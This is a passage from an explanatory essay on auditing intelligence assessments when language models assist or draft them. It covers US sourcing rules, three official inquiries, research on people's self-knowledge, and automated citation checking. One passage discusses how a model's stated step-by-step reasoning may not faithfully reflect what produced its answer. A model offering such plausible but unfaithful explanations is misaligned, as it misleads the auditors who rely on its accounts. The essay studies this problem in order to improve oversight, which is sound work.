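# Whether AI-assisted analysis makes intelligence easier to audit than human analysis

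## What an audit of an intelligence assessment has to establish

An intelligence assessment is a finished document in which an intelligence service gives decision-makers its judgments on questions such as how close a foreign government is to a working weapon or whether a ceasefire will hold. Its readers rarely see the material behind it. Martin's *AI and expertise*, an essay from the Center for the Study of Intelligence at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), describes intelligence as a delegation in which policymakers rely on others to gather and interpret information, because they cannot sit in on another country's deliberations or inspect its missiles themselves. In an audit, someone who did not do the analysis checks this delegated work by examining what the assessment rests on and how its writers reached their judgments.

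For most of the profession's history, analysts did much of the work of an assessment in their heads and wrote little of it down. Large language models, which learn to produce text by training on enormous quantities of it, now do part of that work, and a computer can save every search, document and draft. But nobody can fully follow how the models reach their answers. Whether AI assistance makes an assessment easier to audit depends on what the auditor is trying to find out.

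### From source reports to a judgment

Analysts start from source reports, which are single items of collected information, such as an agent's account, an intercepted call, a reading of a satellite image or a news article. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) gives a hypothetical example of how much an analyst adds to these reports. A surveillance team follows the subject of an espionage investigation and reports that the subject ran red lights, drove the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over. An analyst who summarizes this by writing that the subject drove "evasively" has added a motive that the team did not report.

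That one adverb depends on several selections and assumptions. The analyst selected this report from everything in the files, and these details from the report. They assumed that people who drive like this are trying to shake off a tail, and that the subject was driving. McMahon then imagines a second report establishing that somebody else was driving. The observed details would still be accurate, but the analyst would have to drop the characterization. The analyst also uses the assumptions to reach a judgment, perhaps that the subject knows about the surveillance, and states how sure they are.

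American intelligence agencies have fixed definitions for these layers. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, sets them out in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive usually called ICD 203. It defines assumptions as suppositions that frame or support an argument, and judgments as conclusions drawn from information, analysis and assumptions together. It also divides how sure an analyst is into likelihood and confidence. Likelihood is how probable the event is, and analysts must express it in a set vocabulary: "unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent, "likely" 55 to 80, and "almost certain" 95 to 99. Confidence is how well supported the judgment is, given the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic, and the analyst's grasp of the topic. An analyst can think an event very likely and have low confidence in that estimate. Because readers confuse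 the two, the directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

### Five questions

Call an assessment auditable if it leaves a record from which an outsider can answer these questions:

1. What does each statement rest on? In the driving case the auditor wants the surveillance report, the passage in it, and some indication of how well the team could see the car.
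2. What did the analyst search, and what did they leave out? Suppose the subject had two convictions for drunk driving. The auditor needs to know whether the analyst never looked for such a record, looked and missed it, or read it and set it aside.
3. Which assumptions link the evidence to the judgment? Somebody has to have noticed that "the subject was driving" is an assumption.
4. Why this conclusion and not another? A drunk driver and a lost one would produce much the same report.
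5. Who or what changed the text, and who approved it? A reviewer may have turned "possibly" into "probably", and so may a piece of software.

Answering one of these questions does not guarantee an answer to the next. For example, an auditor could have a perfect endnote to the surveillance report and still know nothing about the convictions.

None of the five asks whether the assessment was right. An analyst who guessed may turn out to be correct, and one who documented every step may not. A single outcome does not settle much anyway: if analysts use "likely" as ICD 203 defines it, then 20 to 45 percent of the events they call likely should fail to happen. Accuracy shows only across many judgments. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the probability *p* that the analyst stated and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

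Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

An audit of an intelligence assessment has to show how analysts reached their judgment, so that a miss can be traced to the bad report or unnoticed assumption behind it. Accuracy scores can't show this because they use only dated probabilities and outcomes, with nothing about sources, assumptions or rejected alternatives. Under the Brier score, for example, where lower is better, a forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A service could use such scores to learn exactly how often it is right without knowing why. An audit can also be done before the outcome is known, when a decision-maker needs it. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, a Cipher Brief essay by practitioners who build AI-assisted intelligence programs, argues for recording analysts' reasoning in great detail. It adds that the recording does not in itself make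 analysts more accurate, but lets them measure their accuracy and diagnose their errors.

### What the American rules require

Congress ordered the present standards in a 2004 reform law, after the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs, and ODNI first issued ICD 203 in 2007. The directive requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, and based on all available sources. It also sets nine "tradecraft" standards, only one of which is accuracy. Analysts should describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, distinguish information from assumptions and judgments, and assess alternatives. They should also address the customer's needs, argue clearly, explain any change from earlier judgments, make accurate judgments, and use visual material where it helps.

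The companion directive on sourcing, ICD 206, is much more detailed. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, as it is titled, requires analysts to write an endnote whenever the text cites a source directly, and whenever a judgment, an estimate, an alternative view or a confidence level depends on one. The endnote gives the originator, a title, a date, a page number where there is one, classification markings, and an identifier that lets a reader with access retrieve the document. It should point to the most original source available. A source descriptor accompanies it, either in the main text or in the note, and briefly describes whatever affects the source's credibility, such as its access, its motives, its age, or the chance that an adversary planted it. An analyst who substantially alters the descriptor that came with an intelligence report must indicate the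 change and give a reason.

This is a strong rule for establishing what each statement is based on. A cleared reader who doubts the word "evasively" can go straight to the surveillance report.

The record of what the analyst searched and left out is much thinner, partly by design. ODNI wants enough sourcing for readers to judge the quality and scope of the sources "while avoiding exhaustive source listings". ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) repeats the phrase and explains that shorter listings speed up decisions about re-using a product. Analysts may add supplementary citations for background or further reading, but not "solely to delineate the overall scope of analytic inquiry or research". An analyst who appended everything they had read, so that an outsider could see what they passed over, would therefore be breaking the rule. The rule suits readers with little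 time, but it also means that the endnotes list only the reports used in the argument. ODNI strongly encourages, but does not require, a summary statement on the source base as a whole, covering its weaknesses and any conflicts between sources. This statement can reveal a contrary report that the analyst read, but not one that the analyst never found, and neither directive requires anyone to keep the search terms.

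Agencies can also discard some of the sourcing record after a set period. They must keep a record of a source that is a changing web page, a phone conversation, a chat session or a briefing for at least one year. If the assessment has a stated time horizon, they must keep it for that horizon or five years, whichever is shorter. The assessment itself stays on file, so an inquiry that opens three years after the release of an assessment with no stated time horizon may find an endnote citing a conversation but no surviving record of what was said. Coverage also has gaps, because agencies nominate the types of product to which ICD 206 applies and can request exemptions. In a crisis they can publish first and supply the sourcing up to 30 days later.

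Under ICD 203, analysts should state an assumption when it is "the linchpin of an argument" or bridges a key gap in the information, and explain what follows if it proves wrong. They can only do this for assumptions they have noticed. In the driving case, nobody may have recognized the driver's identity as an assumption, and then no rule about stating assumptions would catch it. Analysts should also identify and assess plausible alternatives, and a good product will explain why they ranked them lower. But that explanation is an argument written for a reader after the analyst has reached a conclusion, and it may not match how the analyst reached it.

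ICD 206 covers products that an agency has "reviewed or validated", and it requires the agency to keep the final version with its sources. It does not require the agency to keep drafts, reviewers' edits or the name of the person who approved them, so an auditor may be unable to tell who changed the text. ODNI evaluates hundreds of finished products from across the agencies, surveys analysts and managers, interviews senior customers, and reports the results to Congress every year. But its evaluators grade the finished document and mostly cannot see how it was produced.

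Neither directive was written with language models in mind. McMahon notes that ICD 203 does not explicitly address technology. Its requirement to describe "methodologies" could be read to include noting an AI tool's role, but analysts may not know when software filtered or organized the material that reached them. Pangea Research notes that a separate standard for open-source material, ICS 206-01, covers how to document AI use, and ODNI now also has a directive on AI, ICD 505. An archived copy of ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* lists all of these, with a notice that the policies are under review.

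### What AI now does in analysis

Software does much of its work before an analyst starts reading. The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it* reports that a National Security Agency program identifies speakers and translates across more than 90 languages, so that analysts can triage millions of intercepted communications and concentrate on the relevant fraction. McMahon lists face recognition, object detection in images, and an FBI system that helps to identify and prioritize tips. In each case software decides, or helps to decide, what a person will look at. An analyst can hardly list a recording as "left out" if a triage system never showed it to them. Edmondson's *Judgment Under tempo* argues that digital platforms have similar selection effects on judgment, because they reward speed and legibility, and that these effects rarely appear as immediate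 errors.

The next step is summary. The CIA's OSIRIS platform uses a language model to summarize open-source material and answer questions about it through a chatbot. The Aspen Institute (2024) stressed that OSIRIS "does not produce analytic products" and only helps specialists make sense of large volumes of information.

In a speech on April 9, 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) described it that way, while Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) said no human was involved, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, called the report fully autonomous. These claims differ, because a person may have chosen the question, picked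 the databases or read the result before it went out. Neither Defense One nor Semafor reports whether anyone did, or what the report was about. Semafor's suggestion that it may be the first report of its kind should also be treated with some caution. Breaking Defense quotes Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth on National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency products that are labeled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) and go out with "no human hands" taking part. Such a label identifies who or what wrote the text, but only in the broadest terms.

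Most of what Ellis announced was assistance for analysts. Within two years, AI "coworkers" will be part of all the agency's analytic platforms, where they will flag trends, edit for clarity, help to draft key judgments and compare drafts against the tradecraft standards. He said the tool "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but drafting key judgments seems to involve some of that thinking, since they are the sentences a busy decision-maker reads. McMahon had already warned in 2024 that the tool's suggestions may become difficult to separate from the analyst's own thinking, citing studies in which knowledge workers let an AI tool's judgment replace their own. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. The agency also wants models from several vendors, so a useful record will have to identify which model did what.

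Intelligence agencies are under political pressure to adopt AI quickly. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that the president had directed the FBI and ODNI to build "deep, proactive" relationships with the companies making the most advanced models. Weeks later, CIA director John Ratcliffe rejected the idea of waiting for a risk-free approach (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*).

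### Two claims about the machine's record

People who expect AI to help the auditor start from what the rules above leave unrecorded. *After the Intelligence Cycle* makes the case most fully. The finished document leaves out the alternatives an analyst considered and the source biases they weighed, which The Cipher Brief essay calls a "lost layer of metadata". Analysts dropped this material because recording it by hand took too long, but software can record it automatically. A system can keep a run log, meaning the saved inputs, instructions, model version, searches, retrieved documents and outputs of one machine run. It can also attach a provenance record to every item, showing where the item came from, how it was found, and which analyst accepted or challenged it. In the driving case, an auditor could see that a search returned forty reports, that the analyst opened six, and that the convictions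 were in a seventh that the analyst did not open. ICD 206 keeps such a list out of the endnotes, but a log can hold it without lengthening the assessment. *After the Intelligence Cycle* was written by people who build such systems and so have an interest in the argument, and it concedes that the approach has yet to be demonstrated over a long track record.

The opposing claim is that no log shows how a model reached its conclusion. A language model computes its answer using billions of numbers set during training, and no programmer wrote the rule by which three traffic violations became "evasive". The log preserves the inputs and outputs. It can also preserve the model's stated reasoning, the step-by-step text it offers as its explanation, but that text is another output. It is faithful only if it reflects what actually produced the conclusion, and an auditor cannot tell that by reading it.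 This problem is called opacity, meaning that an examiner cannot know or understand the workings that matter. A long file of plausible reasons might even leave the auditor worse off than a short one, because the auditor could mistake it for the real explanation.

Advocates of logging concede some of this. The same essay accepts that a model's account of its reasoning "cannot be relied upon as a faithful record", and concludes that people should make the judgments while the machine handles the volume and records what they decided. Analysts are opaque too, and their explanations of their own judgments are not guaranteed to be faithful either. But this is a weaker reply to the opacity claim when an analyst signs a judgment that a model drafted, because the auditor then has two opaque processes to examine.

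The claims about logging and opacity conflict less than they first appear to, because they mostly concern different questions. Logging is most promising for showing what a statement rests on, what the search covered, and who changed the text. Opacity makes it hard to establish why the model preferred one conclusion to another and what unstated assumptions it absorbed in training. The difficulty of an audit therefore depends heavily on what the AI is used for. If it only retrieves documents for a person to read, most of the opacity objection no longer applies. Some of it remains because modern search tools also rank documents with learned models, and a log of the forty reports a search returned won't show why the one that mattered ranked forty-first and was left out.

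## What inquiries could reconstruct from human analysts' records

A gap in a machine's log makes its work harder to audit than a human analyst's only if the analyst would have left a better record. The best evidence about human records comes from official inquiries, in which investigators with security clearances spent months trying to work out how analysts had reached American assessments. Three of these inquiries cover an unreliable source, disputed edits by managers, and a judgment that analysts wrote in a hurry under political attention. They show more than an ordinary audit could, since very few assessments get this much scrutiny. They may also make human records look worse than they usually are, because inquiries tend to follow failures and complaints.

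### Curveball and the 2002 estimate

In October 2002, the American intelligence agencies issued a joint assessment, called a National Intelligence Estimate, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction (WMD). It stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Iraq had none, and a presidential commission, known as the WMD Commission, spent much of its time investigating why the agencies were wrong. In its opening letter, the commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) mainly blames poor collection, serious errors of analysis, and a failure to make clear how much of the analysis was assumption. The commissioners had access to every document the agencies had used, and they and their staff interviewed hundreds of officials.

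The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, a chapter of that report, traces the biological weapons judgment to an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. In the late 1990s the agencies had said only that Iraq could have such weapons. Curveball then told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was producing biological agents in mobile plants. The service passed on his claims but would not let Americans question him. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) sent out almost 100 reports from him. Its officers did not try to vet him, because they thought that was the analysts' job. His story was consistent and plausible, but the analysts had no way to check anything else about it.

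The commission could see the caveats disappear by reading the assessments in order. In December 2000 the agencies attributed the claim to a single source and said they could not confirm it. By October 2001 CIA weapons analysts judged that Iraq was still producing at least three biological agents. The 2002 estimate cited "multiple sensitive sources". Three of the other sources had supplied only one report each, and the DIA had already declared one of the three a fabricator. The estimate called Curveball "credible", which apparently meant only that his descriptions were technically plausible, but most readers would have taken it as a judgment of his honesty. An auditor with access to the source reports could have discovered the imbalance among the sources in 2002 by counting each one's reports.

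The doubts about Curveball are much harder to trace. A Defense Department employee on loan to the CIA met him in May 2000 and noticed that he seemed to have a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the foreign service had said he spoke none. The employee mentioned these concerns informally. An e-mail about the hangover reached supervisors on February 4, 2003, the day before Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims at the United Nations. Other written warnings came much earlier. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that some of Curveball's behavior was typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of his reporting. The CIA's biological weapons analysts knew of these concerns but remained confident in him, and the estimate did not convey the problems.

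The commission learned of the bluntest warning about Curveball in an interview. The head of the CIA division that dealt with the foreign service described a lunch in the autumn of 2002 at which that service's representative called Curveball crazy, said he might be a fabricator, and added that the service would deny this if anyone asked. The e-mails that followed were milder. Before a meeting on December 19, a manager in the division wrote that the foreign service had "developed some doubts" and that Curveball may have been "embellishing, a bit". At the meeting, by her account, she argued adamantly against relying on him. The next day an official circulated a memo that listed the reasons for believing him and played down her objections. The commission concluded that the criticism "grew less pointed when expressed in writing" and as it moved up the hierarchy. Someone auditing only the documents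 would have seen a much milder disagreement than actually took place.

Even with interviews, the commission could not establish exactly what the CIA's leaders knew. The division chief said he had told the deputy director, John McLaughlin, that Curveball might be a fabricator. Two colleagues remembered him describing the conversation around that time. McLaughlin remembered no such meeting and had none on his official calendar. The division chief also said he had raised the problem with the CIA's director, George Tenet, by telephone the night before Powell's speech. Tenet confirmed the call but said they had not discussed Curveball. The commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard doubts in some form, but could not tell how detailed they were.

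Some of the assumptions were written down, although nobody had labeled them as assumptions. In a memo for a senior policymaker, the CIA reasoned that United Nations inspectors' years of fruitless searches for the mobile plants "indicate they are well hidden", which follows only if the plants exist. Other assumptions came out in interviews. A CIA analyst told the commission that in 2001 two foreign services had pointed out a wall, visible in satellite images, across the route that Curveball said the trailers used. Analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. The commission thought it reasonable, given Iraq's history, to start from the hypothesis that Iraq still had weapons. But this hypothesis "hardened into a presumption", and analysts began to treat contrary evidence as a sign of concealment. Because the change was gradual, there may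 never have been a specific moment that anyone could have recorded.

An official who had organized the December meeting told the commission that, without Curveball, the judgment had one other human source "but not much more". This was an informal version of a source-removal test, in which analysts rerun an analysis without a given source to measure how far the conclusion depended on it. Nobody could do the full test, because the analysts had already read almost 100 of Curveball's reports and could no longer judge the evidence as if they had not.

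### Who changed the reports at Central Command

In 2015 two complainants alleged that senior intelligence officials at US Central Command, the military headquarters responsible for the Middle East, were altering analysts' reports to make the campaign against the Islamic State look more successful than it was. Unlike the Iraq commission, which mostly lacked a record of what people had said, the investigators had an enormous written record, but they still could not answer some basic questions.

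The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Unclassified Report of Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* (2017) describes how a team of more than 30 people, including intelligence analysts, digital forensics specialists and statisticians, interviewed 120 witnesses in 152 interviews. The team searched more than 17 million documents and files, including about 2 million e-mails. They used keyword searches to select more than 425,000 of these and reviewed them all. The full investigation opened in September 2015, and the unclassified report came out in January 2017.

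The team also drew a random sample of 140 of the 1,301 finished products and searched for their drafts. They found more than 3,400 versions. Inconsistent file names had left gaps, but the team could compare the first and last versions of 137 products. Of these, 67 had changed in substance, and 32 contained edits that made either the Islamic State or the Iraqi forces look stronger or weaker. The team could identify who had made those edits, or at least the level of management, for only 9 of the 32 products. They could find a reason for just one, where a senior official had noted on the draft that a piece of information was out of date.

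In many cases, therefore, investigators could show that a sentence had changed but not who had changed it. Ordinary version-control software would have recorded the account and time of each edit. The reasons for an edit are harder to recover, because somebody has to write them down. Editors often worked at night, after the analysts who wrote the drafts had gone home, and seldom explained their changes afterwards. In one product, the team found "flee" changed to "leave". Some analysts saw such edits as a way to soften bad news about Iraqi forces, while other witnesses said the leaders wanted unemotional terms that a military commander would understand. The edit alone is consistent with both explanations.

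The Department of Defense Inspector General did not substantiate the allegation of falsification and found no intentional or systematic distortion. But in a 2015 ODNI survey, 45 of the 119 Central Command analysts and managers who responded (38 percent) thought someone had tried to distort or suppress analysis in the face of persuasive evidence. Investigators found "some basis" for this perception and blamed much of it on the leaders' poor communication.

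The numbers are less reassuring than the overall finding may suggest. Individual edits made the Islamic State look weaker 30 times and stronger 15 times, which fits what the complainants alleged. This difference was not statistically significant at the 90 percent level by the team's test, so the team could not rule out chance. Seven edits made the Iraqi forces look stronger and eight made them look weaker. The team also judged the tone of whole products, and found that nine had become more favorable to the Islamic State and five less favorable. That difference was significant, and it was the opposite of what the complainants alleged.

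The comparison of drafts also missed two things. The team did not count information that editors had added after the first draft, because they could not tell whether it came from new intelligence or from a changed view of the old. And some analysts had begun to censor themselves by leaving out assessments that they expected their leaders to reject, which a comparison of drafts cannot detect. Investigators learned of the self-censorship from people, who did not always agree about what they had told each other. The commander of the intelligence center said that he had warned the intelligence director, Major General Steven Grove, 8 or 10 times that analysts felt a narrative was being imposed on them, but Grove remembered one such warning.

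### The 2016 assessment of Russian election interference

In December 2016 US intelligence agencies assessed that Russia had tried to influence that year's presidential election. Their most disputed judgment was that Vladimir Putin had "aspired" to help Donald Trump win. More than eight years later the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered the agency's analysts to examine how the assessment was produced. Although the resulting *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) is short, its reviewers could reconstruct a lot because many of the participants had put their disagreements in e-mails.

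The CIA's main authors had less than a week to write the draft and less than two days to coordinate it with other agencies. Most participants from those agencies first saw the draft and the most sensitive reporting behind it at or just before a single meeting on December 19. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA) then wrote that his analysts were not "fully comfortable" with the time they had been given. On December 30, the date of the assessment, the two leaders of the CIA center responsible for Russia wrote that the "aspired" judgment was weakly supported and unnecessary, and asked for it to be removed. The judgment stayed in, and the CIA and FBI had high confidence in it while the NSA had moderate confidence. In this case, an auditor can identify who dissented and when.

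The reviewers could also check the sources. The assessment cited 173 reports from the three agencies and 74 open sources, but the "aspired" judgment relied heavily on one highly classified report. One clause in that report was so ambiguous that a senior operations officer said "five people read it five ways". The reviewers checked the raw intelligence and found that the authors' reading fit it best. They also found that the assessment omitted contrary evidence. It cited part of one credible report but left out another part, which suggested that Putin was more ambivalent about who won, and it left out a small body of other reporting that suggested the same. An auditor following the endnotes would have found the partly cited report but not the others.

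The review says less about why any of this happened, and it criticizes the omission without explaining it. The NSA had mentioned the possibility of an alternative judgment, but nobody developed one in the assessment, so the reviewers had no written comparison to examine. They thought the agency heads' close involvement had probably influenced participants, although the drafting officers consistently said they had not felt pressured to reach particular conclusions. The review does not resolve the questions that the schedule raised about political motives at the White House. The CIA often reviews controversial work internally soon afterward, while people still remember it, but it did not do so in this case because officers considered the subject too politically sensitive.

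Much of the public dispute concerns the Steele dossier, a set of unsubstantiated claims about Trump and Russia that a former British intelligence officer compiled with funding from Hillary Clinton's campaign and the Democratic Party. According to Fox News' *Trump slams Brennan and Comey as they may face criminal charges*, John Brennan and James Clapper, who led the CIA and ODNI in 2016, maintained that the analysis did not take the dossier into account and that the dossier appeared only in a separate annex. The Senate Intelligence Committee had earlier described the annex as a compromise with the FBI. The Washington Examiner's *Fact-checking Brennan and Clapper’s false Russiagate narrative in New York Times op-ed* replied that newly released e-mails contradict Brennan. The reviewers quote one in which he wrote that the information "warrants inclusion in the report". The reviewers also found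 that the main text's list of support for the "aspired" judgment referred readers to the annex.

The "aspired" judgment was already in the draft that participants discussed on December 19, and the authors first heard of the dossier on December 20. The dossier therefore can't have led them to write the judgment, which supports part of what Brennan and Clapper say. But the finished text presented the dossier to readers as support for the judgment. The evidence listed under a judgment may include material that played no part in producing it, and an auditor can identify that material only from dated drafts and messages.

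People also dispute what the review means and who had seen the evidence before. When the CIA (2025) released the review, it stressed that experienced career professionals had done the work. The reviewers called the overall assessment "defensible" and much of its tradecraft robust, but The Japan Times noted that Ratcliffe did not mention the review's support for the earlier conclusion when he published it. DiResta (2025), in *Retconning 'Russiagate'*, accused him of encouraging people to rewrite history. The Washington Examiner suggested that the Senate's investigators, who had found no problems with the drafting, lacked the e-mails that Ratcliffe released. The reviewers say they used material the CIA had already provided to congressional investigations, but they do not say which committees had received which messages.

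These records now have legal consequences too. In September 2026 Brennan's lawyer said that a Florida grand jury had subpoenaed Brennan, according to ABC News' *Ex-CIA Director John Brennan issued subpoena in Trump "grand conspiracy" investigation* (2026). The Justice Department is investigating whether former officials conspired against Trump. Whatever the merits of that case, officials who see old e-mails used this way have a reason to raise objections by telephone rather than in writing.

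### Whether auditors agree about the finished document

Almost no assessment gets an inquiry like these. The routine check is ODNI's evaluation of finished products against ICD 203, which is useful only if different evaluators reach similar conclusions about the same document. Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues tested this in *Better Together* (2019). They recruited 15 people who had completed or were studying for research degrees and had experience marking essays. After two hours of training, each person scored the same 64 reports on ODNI's rating scale. The researchers dropped the standard on explaining changes from earlier judgments because the reports covered self-contained, hypothetical problems.

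The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which compares real differences between reports with the noise that raters add:

ICC = V / (V + N/k)

Here *V* is the variation in scores due to differences between the reports, *N* is the variation due to the raters' severity and inconsistency, and *k* is the number of raters whose scores are averaged. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

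| Raters averaged | ICC | Usual description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | Poor |
| 2 | 0.498 | Fair |
| 3 | 0.608 | Good |
| 15 | 0.897 | Excellent |

With a single rater, only about 37 percent of the variation in scores reflected differences between the reports. Marcoci and colleagues therefore recommend at least three raters. Dropping the standard on visual material, which raters applied very inconsistently, raised the share for three raters to 75.9 percent.

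ODNI's actual procedure is better than a lone rater. Van Gelder (2019) explains in *Where might better ratings come from* that two raters reach a consensus and a third checks the result. The experiment averaged independent scores, so it does not show how reliable this procedure is. Discussion could correct mistakes or let the more confident rater win. The experiment's raters were also new to the standards. Experienced evaluators might agree more often, although real intelligence problems are harder to assess. In a companion study, *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018) found that training could substantially improve agreement and that novices' ratings correlated at least moderately with experts' ratings.

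The raters could have agreed without measuring good reasoning. Some complained that the scale rewarded box-ticking, and one felt that it gave credit for "just putting headings and separating information", which a writer or a language model could do without reasoning any better. The National Intelligence University (2024) reports that supporters and many critics of the standards agree that they are necessary for good analysis but do not guarantee it. An evaluator who had only the text of the 2002 estimate could have objected to its vague sourcing, but would not have known about the wall or the lunch.

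### How well people know their own reasons

When documents don't show why analysts reached a conclusion, investigators ask them. There is good evidence that people often give the wrong reasons without lying. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study that asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers strongly favored the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it had mattered when the researchers suggested it.

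Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their behavior largely by using general theories about what causes such behavior. In several of their studies, outsiders who only read a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as the participants. People usually name the real cause correctly when it is also the obvious one, but an auditor may not be able to tell a correct explanation from a plausible one.

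In an experiment on "choice blindness", Johansson, Hall, Sikström and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. In some trials the researchers used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Many gave reasons for a choice they had not made, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) secretly reversed two statements in a paper survey of moral opinions after people had answered. They found that 69 percent of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of what they had originally said.

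The experiments don't show that analysts' accounts of their reasoning are worthless. The participants were mostly making quick choices with little at stake, and many of the options were nearly interchangeable. Intelligence analysts work on a problem for days or years, discuss it with colleagues who disagree, and write drafts. Ericsson and Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report fairly well what they are attending to while they work on a task, but that explanations after the fact are less dependable. When Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the face experiment, an interviewer guided some participants through a careful description of how they had chosen, and those participants detected 80 percent of the swaps.

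None of this shows how accurate trained analysts are about their own reasons when they keep notes. Notes made at the time protect against later invention, because they can prove that an analyst had read a report or considered an alternative by a certain date, but they can't prove that a recorded reason is what moved the analyst. The CIA analyst who defended Curveball in December 2002 cited his detailed and technically accurate reporting, and the support of another source. The commission thought that CIA analysts had placed too much weight on him because his stories fitted what they already believed. Both explanations may be true, and no note would show how much each contributed. An auditor also needs to know that nobody has changed the notes since they were written, because people in the moral survey defended altered answers that they took to be their own.

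### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

If human reasons are this hard to recover, it may be unfair to demand more of a machine. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), by Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues, makes this argument and holds that critics of opaque algorithms overestimate how transparent people are. When we ask an official to justify a decision, we want reasons we can weigh, such as the evidence they relied on and what they were trying to achieve, rather than a description of their neurons. The paper concludes that explanations of algorithmic decisions should generally give the same kind of reasons, and that some proposals for explaining a system's inner workings set the bar higher than is necessary or helpful.

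The inquiries give this argument considerable support. The Iraq commission had unrestricted access and still could not settle what McLaughlin had been told. At Central Command, more than 30 investigators could not find the reason for tone-changing edits in 31 of 32 products. A rule against analysis whose true causes cannot be recovered would have banned most human analysis. The most useful criticisms in these cases also did not depend on knowing what went on in anyone's mind. The CIA's reviewers showed that "high confidence" was unjustified by comparing the judgment with the evidence for it, and they could have done the same if a language model had written the judgment.

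Günther and Kasirzadeh defend the opposite view in *Algorithmic and human decision making: for a double standard of transparency* (2022), arguing that algorithms should sometimes meet higher standards of transparency than people. One of their examples is automated transport, where reasons might not be enough. If a driverless car hits someone, being told that the car "believed" the road was clear does not help much. Engineers need to know which part of the system failed so that they can repair it, and every other car of that model may have the same fault.

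That argument also applies to intelligence. If several agencies use one model, a hidden bias toward detailed technical reporting could affect thousands of assessments at once. The 2002 error also spread widely, but a manager in another part of the CIA noticed the problem and argued with the analysts. The December meeting included two people with different information and views, and investigators could later question each about the other's account. Investigators also knew that analysts had underestimated Iraq's weapons programs before 1991, and could see how embarrassment might make them overcorrect. A model may fail in ways that ordinary experience of people does not help explain, and its stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its conclusion.

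But Günther and Kasirzadeh's conclusion is easier to defend for records than for reasons. Software can keep records with little effort, and an auditor can run a model again without a suspect source, which nobody could do with the analysts of 2002. Agencies can reasonably require this of AI systems even though they never required it of people. A requirement to recover the true cause of every conclusion is harder to defend, because human analysts' records do not come close to meeting it. The human cases do support requiring that someone who can be questioned, and who had the authority to object, take responsibility for the judgment. The commission could reconstruct the argument over Curveball largely because it could still question the people on both sides.

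## Checking each statement against its source

The question of what each statement rests on is the easiest of the five audit questions to automate. A program can follow every endnote in a document, while a busy reviewer would follow only a few. It can do this as easily for an assessment that a person wrote as for one that a model drafted, so AI can help an auditor even when it played no part in writing the analysis.

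### How the check works

SourceCheckup, a system built by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), is a useful model for such a check. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to test whether the web pages that chatbots cite support their medical advice. The paper describing it, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, appeared in a journal in 2025 as *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*.

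SourceCheckup first splits an answer into single statements, because a source may support only part of a sentence. A sentence that gives the rate of a disease as 28.4 percent in men and 1.2 percent in women becomes two statements. In the driving case, "the subject ran red lights and drove evasively" would also become two, and the surveillance report would support the red lights but not the evasion. A doctor compared the original answers with 330 statements that GPT-4 had extracted from them, and found that GPT-4 had invented none and overlooked six.

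The program then downloads each cited page. For an intelligence assessment, it would use the identifier in each endnote to retrieve the report, so it would need access to every classified report that the assessment cites.

Next, GPT-4 checks whether a source contains enough to support a statement. SourceCheckup compares each statement with every source in the same answer and passes it if any of them supports it. An auditor needs a stricter rule, because this one passes a statement whose endnote cites the wrong report as long as another endnote cites the right one. Three doctors independently judged 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4's judgments matched the majority's 88 percent of the time, which was more often than the doctors agreed with each other on average.

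SourceCheckup ends there, but an intelligence check needs two more steps. The program should check whether the agency that issued each report has since corrected it, recalled it or concluded that the informant was lying. It should also trace reports to their original source, so that several reports repeating one informant count as one source. Neither step needs a language model if agencies keep the right records, which they did not do in 2002.

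### The fabrication notice

The known fabricator among the human sources for the 2002 estimate's biological weapons judgment was connected with the Iraqi National Congress (INC), an exile opposition group. The WMD Commission found that analysts at first thought this source corroborated Curveball. In May 2002 the DIA's human intelligence service issued a notice warning of the fabrication, but it did not recall the source's reporting on the mobile plants or attach the notice electronically to the original report. Analysts had to remember the notice and recognize which reports came from that source, which was not always obvious from the text.

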